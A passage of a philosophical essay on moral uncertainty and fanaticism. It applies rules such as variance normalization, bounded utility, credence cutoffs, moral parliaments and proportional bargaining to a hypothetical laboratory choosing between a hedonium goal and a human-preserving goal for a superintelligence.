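Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, starts from a case where comparison looks easy. Someone is certain that she should produce as much value as possible and that pleasure is valuable, but has only a credence of $1 - p$ that beauty is valuable too. Both of her theories say the same thing about how much pleasure matters and why. She can therefore use a unit of pleasure, which Tarsney calls a hedon, to measure everything else. If an aestheton is the amount of beauty that her second theory counts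 as equal to one hedon, the expected value of an option is

$$EV = \text{hedons} + (1 - p) \times \text{aesthetons}$$

Pleasure has to matter for the same reason on both theories. If she thought that pleasure had value independently of anyone's attitudes on one theory, but only because people care about it on the other, she would have no reason to assume that a hedon was worth the same on both.

F and M can hardly share a unit in this way. If M valued each being's pleasure exactly as F does, the pleasure in a universe of hedonium would also count for an enormous amount on M, and M would no longer be moderate. Tarsney suggests that a third theory can connect them. A theory that values pleasure for F's reasons and human survival for M's would determine how much pleasure is worth one human life, and that exchange rate would put F and M on a common scale.

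Tarsney grounds these comparisons in the agent's own beliefs, so a bridging theory only helps someone who has some credence in it. A designer with no credence in any bridging theory may be unable to compare F with M, while a colleague who has the same credences in F and M as the designer, but also believes a bridging theory, can compare them easily. Two colleagues who believe different bridging theories could get different values of $S$.

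Some pairs of theories also cannot be bridged. A Kantian theory that values autonomy may presuppose that selves exist, while a Buddhist theory that values seeing through the illusion of the self denies it, so no consistent theory could contain both. Other bridges allow comparison but bring back fanaticism. A theory combining Kant's ethics with a contract theory might give Kantian reasons absolute priority, since Kant seems to claim that priority when he explains them. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in Kantianism and 0.999 in the contract theory would then have to follow Kant whenever the two theories conflicted. Tarsney is willing to accept this up to a point, and hopes that decision theory will show how to dismiss the most extreme cases.

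### Giving theories an equal say

For theories that share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization. They take the options available, find the average choiceworthiness $\mu_i$ that theory $i$ gives them and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how widely its values spread around that average, and rescale:

$$CW_i^{*}(A) = \frac{CW_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They then maximize expected choiceworthiness using the rescaled values. A theory on which all options are equally good keeps its original values because its standard deviation is zero.

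The aim is to give theories held with equal credence equal influence on the decision. MacAskill and colleagues make this precise in two ways. First, since a theory that values all options equally has no influence, they measure a theory's influence by the distance from its values to the nearest uniform set of values. With the options treated as coordinates, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal standard deviations. Second, they use the idea of voting power. If nobody yet knows how credence will be divided, a tiny increase in the credence given to any theory should improve the decision by the same expected amount on that theory's scale. Owen Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalization satisfies this condition.

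In the laboratory's choice, F gives X a value of $S$ and Y a value of 0. The average is $S/2$ and so is the standard deviation, so the rescaled values are 1 for X and −1 for Y. $S$ has disappeared. M's values become −1 for X and 1 for Y, and

$$EC(X) - EC(Y) = 2(p_F - p_M)$$

X wins only if the holder's credence in F exceeds her credence in M. With their credence of 0.6 in F, the designers choose X, while humanity and the idealized agents choose Y. No finite increase in $S$ changes any of these choices, so the rule is no longer fanatical, and whose credences are used determines the outcome.

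The list of options now matters as well. Suppose someone adds an option Z, which preserves humanity but uses the remaining resources less well than Y does. F gives Z the same value as Y, which is 0, and M gives it 50. The rescaled values are:

| Option | F, without Z | M, without Z | F, with Z | M, with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | −1.22 |
| Y | −1 | 1 | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| Z | | | −0.71 | 0 |

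No holder with any credence in M would pick Z, since Y is as good on F and better on M. But adding it increases the rescaled gap between X and Y more on M than on F, from 2 to about 2.45 on M and from 2 to about 2.12 on F. X now beats Y only if

$$p_F > \frac{2.45}{2.45 + 2.12} \approx 0.536$$

A holder with a credence of 0.52 in F chooses X when the only options are X and Y, but chooses Y when Z is added. So someone who wanted to protect humanity could try to influence a closely divided laboratory by proposing a mediocre plan that nobody would adopt.

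The problem gets worse if the laboratory lists two slightly different ways the AI could carry out Z as separate options, because the threshold then rises to about 0.55. MacAskill and colleagues solve this part of the problem with a measure, which assigns each option a size so that all the sizes add up to 1. Splitting Z then divides its size equally between the two versions, and the threshold stays at 0.536. But somebody still has to choose the sizes, and Z counts unless its size is zero.

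Other methods of rescaling avoid the problem with Z but have others. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. That would leave the threshold at 0.5, because Z is never better than the best option or worse than the worst. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case in which Lockhart's rule covers all possible decisions. Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory on which the best option is saving ten billion lives and the worst is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. She has a credence of 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which lying is among the worst things anyone can do. The rule then treats a lie on the absolutist theory as being as bad as the agony of ten billion people on the utilitarian one, so it forbids her to lie to a murderer to save her family, and would do so even if her credence in absolutism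 were only 0.000001 per cent.

### Rescaling across one decision or all of them

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to compute the variance over the options in the decision at hand, though they say they aren't confident. A person can roughly list those options, but nobody knows how a theory's values are spread over every conceivable option. The drawback is that removing an option nobody would choose can change what she should do, as removing Z does.

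If the standard deviations are taken over all conceivable options, the size of the stakes matters again. Suppose F's standard deviation is ten billion and M's is 50. When $S$ is a trillion, the gap between X and Y is 100 standard deviations on F and 2 on M, so X has higher expected choiceworthiness at any credence in F above about 0.02. The designers choose X, and the other two holders choose Y. If F's standard deviation were one billion, the threshold would be about 0.002, and humanity would choose X too. So under this version, it matters less whose credences are used when the decision is unusually important by F's standards, as the choice of a superintelligence's goal would be.

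A laboratory choosing a goal may have infinitely many options. The geometric argument for variance normalization covers only finitely many, and Baker treats this as a limit on the method. MacAskill and colleagues think that a measure over the options can extend it to infinitely many options and to many unbounded theories, provided that extreme values are rare enough. For example, if F's values double from one group of options to the next, the variance is finite only if each group is less than a quarter the size of the one before. Nobody has said how to measure the space of possible goals, so we can't tell whether F's variance would be finite.

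If X is infinitely good on F, the average is infinite and the standard deviation is undefined, because it requires subtracting infinity from infinity. Surreal numbers avoid this problem. If X is worth $\omega$ and Y is worth 0, the average and the standard deviation are both $\omega/2$, so the rescaled values are 1 and −1, just as they are for a finite $S$. An infinite-stakes theory then has no more influence than any other theory with the same credence. But if Z is better than Y by a small finite amount on F, rescaling makes that difference infinitesimal, so M will almost always determine the choice between Y and Z.

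### Singer, Dudeism and real differences in stakes

Baker argues that the drawbacks of giving theories equal influence outweigh the benefit of avoiding fanaticism. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding ethics in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and complicated and that people should take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling and drinking White Russians, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right. After normalization, though, Dudeism influences her choice as much as Singer's ethics does.

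The best reply is that MacAskill and colleagues recommend the method only where there is no fact about how two theories' stakes compare. If more really is at stake on Singer's view, the two outlooks share a scale and the ordinary rule applies instead. Baker notices this restriction but still examines normalization as a general solution to fanaticism, because the idea is common and because MacAskill and colleagues return to scaling when they discuss fanaticism.

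The reply seems right, but it means that equal say can't rescue Y if F and M are comparable. The laboratory would first have to show that F and M share no unit. That claim is more plausible than it sounds, because Haggstrom's figures for hedonium compare two uses of the Milky Way on a single theory. Someone can accept from these figures that the choice is enormously important by F's standards without taking a view on how those standards relate to M's.

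Variance normalization also goes wrong when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that it and other approaches that avoid comparing theories sometimes prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

Rescaling theories separately for each decision can lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than an available alternative. For example, an AI might have a credence of 1/3 in each of three theories and face three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, yes is better by 1 unit on two of the theories and worse by 10 on the third, which is a different theory each time. With only two options, rescaling makes every preference the same size, so yes wins all three decisions by two to one. On each theory, the total result is 8 units worse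 than if the AI had always answered no.

### Uncertainty about the scale

A person who thinks theories share a scale may still not know the exchange rate between them. Tarsney compares her to Gerald, who wants to reduce pain in humans and grasshoppers but doesn't know how strongly a grasshopper feels pain when its nerves fire. Gerald can list the possible answers, give each a credence and average them, weighted by credence. Tarsney thinks someone committed to maximizing expected choiceworthiness should treat exchange rates the same way.

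Averaging tends to favour large stakes. Suppose a holder is 99.9 per cent sure that $S$ is 10 and 0.1 per cent sure that it is a trillion. Her expected $S$ is about a billion, so she chooses X whether her credence in F is humanity's 0.01 or the idealized agents' 0.000001. The argument that credences hardly matter then also applies to credences about the scale.

The average also depends on which theory's unit stays fixed. Suppose a holder thinks it equally likely that F's stakes are a million times M's and that M's are a million times F's. If she sets M's stakes at 1, F's expected stakes are about 500,000, and X wins at any credence in F above about 1 in 500,000. If she sets F's stakes at 1, M's expected stakes are about 500,000, and X wins only if her credence in F is above about 0.999998. With the first calculation she chooses X if she has the designers' credence or humanity's, and with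 the second she chooses Y whichever of the three credences she has. If there were a universal scale, she could choose between the calculations by forming credences about where each theory's stakes lie on it, though those credences would again be her own.

In the case called Doug's Lie, a credence of only 0.01 in absolutism is enough to stop Doug from telling a mildly harmful lie that would save ten lives. MacAskill and colleagues use uncertainty about scales in their answer to this case.

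One way to keep absolutism from dominating the decision is to treat it as a theory that only ranks options, so that it ranks lying below not lying without specifying how much worse lying is. MacAskill and colleagues combine such theories using the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by the number of options a theory ranks below it minus the number ranked above it. With two options, Doug's credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favors lying, outweighs his credence of 0.01 in absolutism, so the rule favors lying.

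Their other answer keeps absolutism's infinite gap between lying and saving lives but questions where utilitarianism fits on that scale. They write each choiceworthiness as a pair of numbers, and the second number matters only when the first is tied. On absolutism, lying has −1 as its first number, and saving ten lives has 10 as its second. Utilitarianism can be scaled to agree with absolutism about how much a life matters, which puts all its values in the second number. It can instead be scaled to agree about how bad the lie is, which puts all its values in the first number and makes saving lives enormously important.

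| Theory | Value of lying | Value of not lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism matched on lives | (0, 9.9) | (0, 0) |
| Utilitarianism matched on lying | (99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) | (0, 0) |

If Doug's credence in the version matched on lying is $q$ and his credence in absolutism is $a$, lying has an expected value of $99q - a$ in the first place. He should lie if $q$ is at least 1/99 of $a$, because the second place favours lying if the first is tied. With a credence of 0.01 in absolutism, he needs a credence of only about 0.0001 in the version matched on lying. (The table's figures imply that the lie costs 0.1 units. With the cost of 0.01 stated in the story, 99 would become 999 and the fraction would be 1/999.)

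The verdict is intuitive, but the reason for it is strange. Doug's credence of nearly 0.99 in the ordinary version of utilitarianism only breaks ties. He lies because he has a tiny credence in a version that gives saving lives the same overwhelming priority that absolutism gives honesty, so one high-stakes theory has outweighed another. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to match the theories on the value of saving lives, and they acknowledge that pairs of numbers may not fit their universal scale.

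It also matters whose credences Doug uses. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in absolutism, but one gives 0.0002 to the version matched on lying and the other gives it 0.00005. The first lies and saves ten people, while the second tells the truth and lets them die. A survey of only their credences in utilitarianism and absolutism would show no difference between them.

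So even if only the scale matters, a laboratory that isn't certain of the scale still has to choose whose credences to use. It needs credences about scales, and those also have to come from the designers, humanity or idealized agents. Humanity would be an especially awkward source, since hardly anyone has an opinion about how to put utilitarianism and absolutism on a common scale.

### Machines that weigh moral theories

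Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman ran some of the earliest experiments on this problem for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train simple agents on small grids that represented trolley problems. A trolley rolls towards a group of people, and the agent can either do nothing or stand on a switch to send the trolley towards one bystander. Every harm counts in the researchers' utilitarian theory, but only harms the agent causes count in their deontological theory.

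Ecoffet and Lehman assumed that the theories shared no scale, and tested variance normalization and Nash voting as ways to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Nash voting used a separate learning process for each theory and gave each an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions over an episode. The agent multiplied each theory's votes by its credence and took the action with the largest total.

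With a single trolley problem, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people the trolley threatened. Each process learned to spend its whole budget because there was no later decision to save votes for. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the agent couldn't foresee how many people the second would threaten, the processes learned to save votes if the first threatened only a few, so the number of people affected the outcome.

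Variance normalization responded to the number of people even with a single trolley problem, although $S$ disappeared in the laboratory's choice. This is because Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations the agent encountered, rather than over the options in one decision. The utilitarian theory therefore counted for more when more people than usual were on the track. That partly answers Baker's complaint that equal say ignores stakes, although it compares the stakes of a decision only with those of other decisions under the same theory.

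In another version, the agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, which the deontological theory counted as much worse than using the switch. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of using the switch. It chose to push or to do nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence, so a tiny change in credence could move the agent from one extreme to the other. Variance normalization chose the switch whenever the two credences were fairly close. If a laboratory used variance normalization, a small disagreement about credences might therefore lead to compromise instead of a complete reversal, as long as an intermediate option was available.

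The researchers also added a "doomsday" option that harmed very many people. Neither theory favoured it, but under variance normalization, adding it often changed the agent's choice from using the switch to doing nothing. Doomsday was worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so including it increased the utilitarian theory's variance far more and reduced the weight of that theory's preferences among the other options.

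When their values are applied to a single decision with ten people on the track, the agent uses the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding doomsday raises this threshold to about 0.77. Option Z affected the laboratory's choice for the same reason, but much less. Doomsday did not affect Nash voting.

Ecoffet and Lehman also described how to train an agent in simulation on many different sets of credences, so that designers can change the credences later without retraining it. A laboratory could run such an agent with the designers' credences and then with humanity's, and see whether it behaved differently. That would test the insensitivity claim directly, at least for the simulated situations.

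A more recent proposal, *Accounting for Context* (2026), adjusts the credences themselves to the situation. It focuses on deontology and utilitarianism, and starts from the observation that people fall back on weighing consequences when a situation is too new for any existing rule to fit. If credences shift towards utilitarianism in unfamiliar situations, they would shift most when a superintelligence did something unprecedented, which is also when a theory like F has its largest stakes.

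In that framework every credence lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a system can exclude a theory only by leaving it off the list. *Accounting for Context* also equates low credence in a theory with few advocates for it in a society, but the two can differ. If everyone on Earth has a credence of 0.01 in F, F has no advocates, but humanity's average credence in it is still 0.01.

### Who chooses the method

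The laboratory has to choose between a universal scale, variance normalization over one decision or all of them, bargaining between theories, and other methods. As with F and M, its staff will disagree about which to use. Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that when people disagree about which moral decisions an AI should make, and about which methods would produce them, designers should avoid arbitrary choices. But a non-arbitrary way of choosing a method is itself a method that people can disagree about.

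Suppose the laboratory uses humanity's credences, and its staff are 60 per cent confident in a universal scale on which $S$ is a trillion and 40 per cent confident in variance normalization over the two options. The first method favours X by about 10 billion units, and the second favours Y by 1.96 standard deviations. To weigh these results against each other, the staff would have to decide how many units a standard deviation is worth, which is the kind of question that normalization was supposed to make unnecessary.

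Tarsney thinks an individual can stop a similar regress because rationality requires a basic rule, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, whether or not the person believes in it. That person can then average over the ways of normalizing theories. This may work for one person, but a laboratory's staff could disagree about whether Tarsney has identified the right rule. Robinson argues that existing strategies for ending the regress, when applied to AI design, either stop at a point that is too arbitrary or are too difficult to implement, and proposes a new one for designers.

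## Decision rules that make the credence holder matter again

When $S$ is a trillion, maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads all three credence holders to choose X, although the designers think F is probably true and the idealized agents are almost certain that it's false. Someone can accept that derivation and treat it as a reason to drop the rule, because most of what the two groups believe makes no difference to the rule's answer. Baker reaches a similar conclusion about single agents. He grants that a fanatical rule could be true, but he finds its implications absurd enough to make rival rules look considerably better.

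The table shows what several rivals imply for the laboratory. F and M are again the only theories, $S$ is a trillion, and the numbers in brackets are credences in F.

| Rule | Designers (0.6) | Humanity (0.01) | Idealized agents (0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | X | X | X |
| Maximize expected utility, with a ceiling of 100 | X | Y | Y |
| Ignore credences below 0.00001 | X | X | Y |
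| Follow the most probable theory | X | Y | Y |
| Let delegates vote on X and Y | X | Y | Y |
| Divide the galaxies by credence | 60% to hedonium | 1% to hedonium | 0.0001% to hedonium |
| Do what the true theory requires | X if F is true, Y if M is | the same | the same |

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounding the moral theories themselves didn't work, because nobody can rule out every unbounded one. Expected utility theory puts the limit somewhere else. X can still be a trillion units better than Y on F, but the person deciding converts each theory's figure into a utility, which also reflects her attitude to risk, and maximizes expected utility. Baker illustrates this with

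$$U(x) = 100 \tanh(x/100)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so utility stays between −100 and 100. Ten units of choiceworthiness become 9.97 units of utility, a hundred become about 76, and a trillion or infinitely many become 100.

Suppose X and Y are worth 0 and 100 on M, and a trillion and 0 on F. For someone with credence $p$ in F, the expected utility of X is $100p$ and that of Y is about $76.2(1 - p)$, so X wins only if

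$$p > \frac{76.2}{100 + 76.2} \approx 0.432$$

Only the designers' credence is that high. Raising $S$ further has no effect, because X has already reached the ceiling on F.

Baker objects that the ceiling hides real differences in stakes. In his example, one option is better by 100,000 units on a theory in which the agent has credence 0.49, and the other is better by 10,000 units on a theory in which she has credence 0.51. He thinks she should choose the first option. But under the ceiling both figures become a utility of 100, so the first option has an expected utility of 49 and the second has 51. A higher ceiling would reverse this result, but the same problem would occur at higher stakes.

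Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a worse case involving only ordinary uncertainty. You are almost certain that the world contains ten billion happy people, but there is one chance in $10^{18}$ that you are alone in it. You can choose an act that adds $10^{60}$ happy lives if the world is big, or one that adds a single life if you are alone. If ten billion lives are already close enough to the ceiling on utility, adding the single life has the higher expected utility, whereas a fanatic would bet on something so improbable only for an enormous prize.

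The laboratory would have a related problem with the zero point. Suppose both futures are worth 1,000 units more on M, so that X is worth 1,000 and Y 1,100. M's stakes are still 100 units of choiceworthiness, but near the ceiling that difference amounts to less than a millionth of a unit of utility. The threshold falls from 0.432 to about four in a billion, and all three holders choose X again.

The utility curve bends the other way below zero, which makes an agent seek risks. A certain loss of 100 units has a utility of about −76, while a 70 per cent chance of losing a trillion units has an expected utility of −70, so an AI with this utility function would take the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas count such extreme risk-seeking among the drawbacks of avoiding recklessness.

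### Ignoring small credences

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which Baker also considers, adjusts the probabilities instead of the payoffs. In one version, a cautious agent squares the probability of the better outcome, so a fair coin toss for 10 units is worth 2.5 to her instead of 5. Squaring the idealized agents' credence in F gives $10^{-12}$, so F's trillion contributes only one unit, and they choose Y. But they choose X again once $S$ passes about $10^{14}$, so squaring a credence only raises the stakes at which a theory starts to dominate.

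To prevent a theory from dominating however high its stakes, an agent has to treat some credences as zero. With a cutoff of 0.00001, the idealized agents ignore F and choose Y, while humanity and the designers still choose X. An agent can ignore F in this way without believing it is impossible, so she avoids the objections to having a credence of exactly zero.

However, the verdict can depend on how someone counts theories. If humanity's 0.01 credence in F is split equally among 2,000 amplifications, each has a credence of 0.000005. A rule that applies its threshold to each one separately ignores them all and chooses Y.

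Tail discounting fixes this by applying the cutoff to amounts of value. For each option, it drops any value so high that the probability of getting at least that much is below the cutoff, and does the same for very low values. The 2,000 amplifications then count together, because each makes X worth at least some enormous amount.

Barrett shows that tail discounting is sensitive to value that would exist whatever the agent did, and his point carries over to moral theories. Suppose the idealized agents also have a credence of 0.001 in a theory, H, on which X and Y are both worth a trillion. The probability that X is worth a trillion is then 0.001001, which is above the cutoff, so F's contribution counts again and X leads by almost a million units, even though H gives no reason to prefer either option. Barrett is most attracted to a view that discounts tiny probabilities of *making* a large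 difference. On that view H doesn't affect the comparison, and the idealized agents choose Y.

Baker lists three objections to discounting strategies in general. Yoaav Isaacs points out that an agent who ignores small probabilities treats a lottery that almost certainly pays one penny, but carries a tiny chance of doom, as a guaranteed penny. Petra Kosonen argues that such agents either violate dominance (the principle that an option at least as good in every case, and better in some, is better overall) or become vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that are certain to leave them worse off. Pietro Cibinel argues that discounting either fails to avoid fanaticism or produces circular preferences.

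The cutoff is also hard to justify. If the laboratory lowers it from 0.00001 to 0.0000001, the idealized agents choose X, and neither F nor M gives a reason to prefer one figure to the other.

### Following the most probable theory

My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended, needs no cutoff. The agent does something permitted by the theory in which she has the most credence. F is the designers' favourite, and M is the favourite of humanity and the idealized agents. Stakes don't affect the choice, even if they are infinite, so the theories don't need a common scale.

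The agent does need to know what counts as one theory. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent, so she has to act as an egoist, even when what she is doing is wrong according to all ten versions. In the laboratory, splitting the designers' 0.6 credence in F evenly between two versions makes M their favourite. Splitting humanity's 0.99 credence in M evenly among a hundred versions gives each 0.0099, which makes F humanity's favourite at 0.01.

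A variant called My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible. It adds up the credences in all the theories that permit an option, so splitting a theory makes no difference, and its verdicts match those in the table. But it ignores stakes too. Makins compares moral risk to driving. People wear seat belts although they don't expect to crash, because a crash would be much worse than the inconvenience of the belt. An agent who is 51 per cent sure that an action is slightly better than the alternative, and 49 per cent sure that it's an atrocity, seems to have the same sort of reason for caution.

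### Delegates who trade votes

Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent could handle moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament, and Newberry and Ord develop the idea. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. The designers' parliament could have 60 delegates for F and 40 for M, while humanity's could have one for F and 99 for M. The idealized agents' parliament would need a million delegates for F to get one. If the only options are X and Y and the delegates have nothing to trade, the larger party wins, so F wins in the designers' parliament and loses in the other two.

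Newberry and Ord want minorities to have some influence, so they propose that delegates behave as though a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the agent never has to act on an option that hardly any delegate supported.

Suppose the laboratory adds a compromise, W, which leaves the Milky Way to humanity and turns everything else into hedonium. On F, W is almost as good as X. On M, suppose W is worth 95 units, Y 100 and X nothing. In the designers' parliament, M's delegates expect a 40 per cent chance of Y without a deal, which is worth 40 units to them, so they accept W. F's delegates prefer W to a 60 per cent chance of X, so W passes unanimously. In humanity's parliament, M's delegates expect 99 units without a deal, so they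 reject W. They would accept only a compromise worth more than 99 units to them, or more than 99.9999 units under the idealized agents' credences.

Raising $S$ doesn't improve these terms. F's delegates can obtain more if there are more of them or if their demands sacrifice less value according to M. If M's supporters hardly cared what happened in distant galaxies, even a single delegate for F might obtain most of those galaxies.

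A high-stakes theory can still gain influence by trading votes when the parliament considers several decisions together. Suppose humanity's parliament also faces 99 minor decisions, each with 10 units at stake on M and almost nothing on F. In each one, a vote against M's side gives M's delegates a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 0.1 units. F's delegate can therefore offer them all 99 of its votes, worth 9.9 units in total, in exchange for votes on the choice between X and Y. Each vote for Y over X is worth one unit to M's delegates, so they will give up nine. F then has ten votes out of 100 on that choice, and Y still wins. Even if $S$ were a million times larger, F's delegate would have no more votes to offer.

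Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their parliament can make inconsistent choices. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and one ranks the options A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on one small decision at a time, the agent may make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Combining all decisions into one vote removes the problem, but nobody could work out the result. An AI could presumably simulate a much larger parliament than a person could imagine, though someone would still have to write its rules.

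### Dividing resources by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) begin with a donor called Jane who finds two moral theories plausible. One implies that she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should fund local soup kitchens. They find it intuitive that she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credences. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness, she would usually give it all to one cause.

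If the laboratory divided the universe's hundred billion galaxies in proportion to credence, hedonium would get 60 billion under the designers' credences, one billion under humanity's, and 100,000 under the idealized agents'. The choice of credences would always affect the allocation, but a small change in credence would cause only a small change in hedonium's share. For example, a survey error that raised humanity's credence from 0.01 to 0.011 would transfer 100 million galaxies to hedonium, or 0.1% of the total.

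Proportional division gives no guidance when the options are indivisible. If X and Y are the only options, it doesn't choose between them, and an AI can't preserve humanity to the extent of 99 per cent. Dividing resources can also be disastrous on every theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, both of which are starting to flood. On one theory the rescuer should block the giraffes' shaft, and on another she should block the canaries'. If she divides her bricks between the shafts, debris washes into both and all the animals die.

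They therefore let the theories' representatives trade. Each representative owns a share of the resources in proportion to credence and accepts a deal only if it improves on the proportional division. To choose between deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the option $a$ with the largest product of gains over the fallback $d$:

$$(CW_1(a) - CW_1(d)) \times (CW_2(a) - CW_2(d))$$

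In their example, Jane has equal credence in a theory on which she should fund fertility treatment and one on which she should fund contraception. If each theory's representative spends half the money on its preferred cause, the effects cancel and both gains are zero. If both fund malaria nets, which each theory values at 3, the product of the gains is 9, and no other use of the money gives a higher product.

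Multiplying every value on one theory by a million multiplies every product by a million, so the same deal still wins. Amplifying a theory therefore doesn't increase its influence. Kaczmarek and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the bargainers don't need a common scale, which the standard rule requires.

But the result depends on the fallback, which is what happens if bargaining fails. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt considered fallbacks other than the proportional one. If no deal meant that the laboratory built nothing, F's representative would start with no galaxies, whatever the credence in F. A laboratory that adopts bargaining must choose a fallback, and that choice can shift the outcome as much as changing whose credences it uses.

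### When nobody's credences count

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, think an agent should do what the true moral theory requires, however uncertain she is about which theory that is. On this view, called externalism, all three credence holders should choose X if F is true and Y if M is true, so it makes no difference whose credences the laboratory uses.

An AI ordered to do what the true moral theory requires would still need credences to act on, like one with the goal of moral rightness. Externalists may be right that an AI that guesses wrong has acted wrongly even if its reasoning was faultless, but that gives a laboratory very little help in designing one.

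### Uncertainty about the rule

The laboratory's staff can't be certain which of these rules is right. If they ought to weigh the rules by credence and stakes, their uncertainty may bring fanaticism back.

Baker explains this using "meta-choiceworthiness", his term for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty. He compares two rules using his earlier example of an agent who has a credence of 0.00001 in a fanatical theory.

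| Option | Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Maximize expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the moderate theory | 10 | 9.97 |
| Follow the fanatical theory | 15 | 5 |

If the fanatical theory's stakes are infinite, the 15 becomes infinity and the other three numbers barely change. Baker draws no practical conclusion, since there is no accepted way to weigh one column against the other. But someone who follows the utility column has to explain why she may do so when infinitely more seems to be at stake in the other column.

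The same thing can happen to the idealized agents. X leads by about a million units of expected choiceworthiness, and Y by about 76 units of expected utility. If the agents weigh the two rules by credence and treat the units as equal, they choose X whenever their credence in maximizing expected choiceworthiness exceeds about 0.00008, so even an agent who was 99.99 per cent sure of the utility rule would choose X.

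But they don't have to treat the units as equal. Multiplying every utility by a million doesn't change the utility rule's verdicts, but Y then leads by 76 million under that rule. X wins only if their credence in the rival rule exceeds about 0.987. Putting decision rules on a common scale is at least as hard as putting moral theories on one.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument from Harsanyi's theorem does not require comparing units, and it implies that even an agent who is nearly certain that value is bounded will normally be reckless. But its assumptions exclude some of the rivals above. My Favourite Theory violates the requirement to prefer an option that is better on one theory and no worse on the rest, and an externalist can deny that there are any such requirements. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result could be read as supporting these views.

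Bentham's Bulldog extends his argument about bounded and unbounded value to rules that ignore small risks. Suppose you have equal credence in four views, which combine bounded or unbounded value with maximizing expected utility or ignoring small risks. One deal gives you 500 billion units if value is unbounded and you should maximize expected utility. Three other deals give you 50,000 units each, one on each remaining view. He argues, as before, that the largest finite prize is better than the smaller ones, and that a minuscule chance of infinite value on the same view is better than all of them. To avoid this conclusion, he says, you must either give up transitivity (the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) or prefer 50,000 units on one view to 500 billion on another.

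Michael O'Connor's objection to counting value like apples also applies to every step here. He says that no natural unit combines two apples with two pears, and that people appraise the importance of an action or the excellence of a life without tallying it. The reply that particular comparisons are enough seems strongest where two views differ only about risk, since a happy life is presumably worth the same whether or not one should ignore small chances of creating it. The reply seems weaker where one view bounds value and the other doesn't.

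Someone who ignores small credences can also reply by applying her cutoff to both moral theories and decision rules, so that a credence of one in ten billion in fanaticism counts as zero. This is consistent, though it won't persuade anyone who doubts the cutoff. It protects her as long as her credence in fanaticism is that low, but few people who have read the arguments for fanaticism could say theirs is.

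Baker suggests a more general response, denying that any higher-order rule exists. Perhaps one true decision theory governs both moral and ordinary uncertainty, and it isn't fanatical. Someone who doesn't know which theory that is should follow it anyway, and no further guidance is available to her. This is externalism about decision theory without externalism about morality. It would block the argument from meta-choiceworthiness, but its defenders have to explain why an agent's moral doubts should affect what she does while her doubts about decision theory shouldn't. Baker leaves that to future research.

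The proposal suits an AI better than a person in one respect, because engineers can build in a single rule that the AI would apply without weighing alternatives. The laboratory's staff would still have to choose the rule, and they would have nothing to guide them in their uncertainty.

### Whose attitude to risk

Fanaticism may be right, and if it is, the laboratory shouldn't reject a rule for being fanatical. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, warns that people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities and argues that those who reject it are committed to something worse.

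One of the main arguments of this kind proceeds by small steps. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers $10^{50{,}000}$ years, with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working. Someone who wants to avoid this outcome and keep transitivity must refuse at least one trade, even though it offers a vastly larger prize at nearly the same odds.

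With the ceiling of 100 in the laboratory, a holder with a credence of 0.44 in F chooses X once $S$ is large enough, while a holder with 0.43 chooses Y however large $S$ becomes. Under a fanatical rule, the second holder would also choose X, at a slightly larger $S$. So a rule that makes the choice of credence holder matter can also make a tiny difference between holders decisive, however high the stakes.

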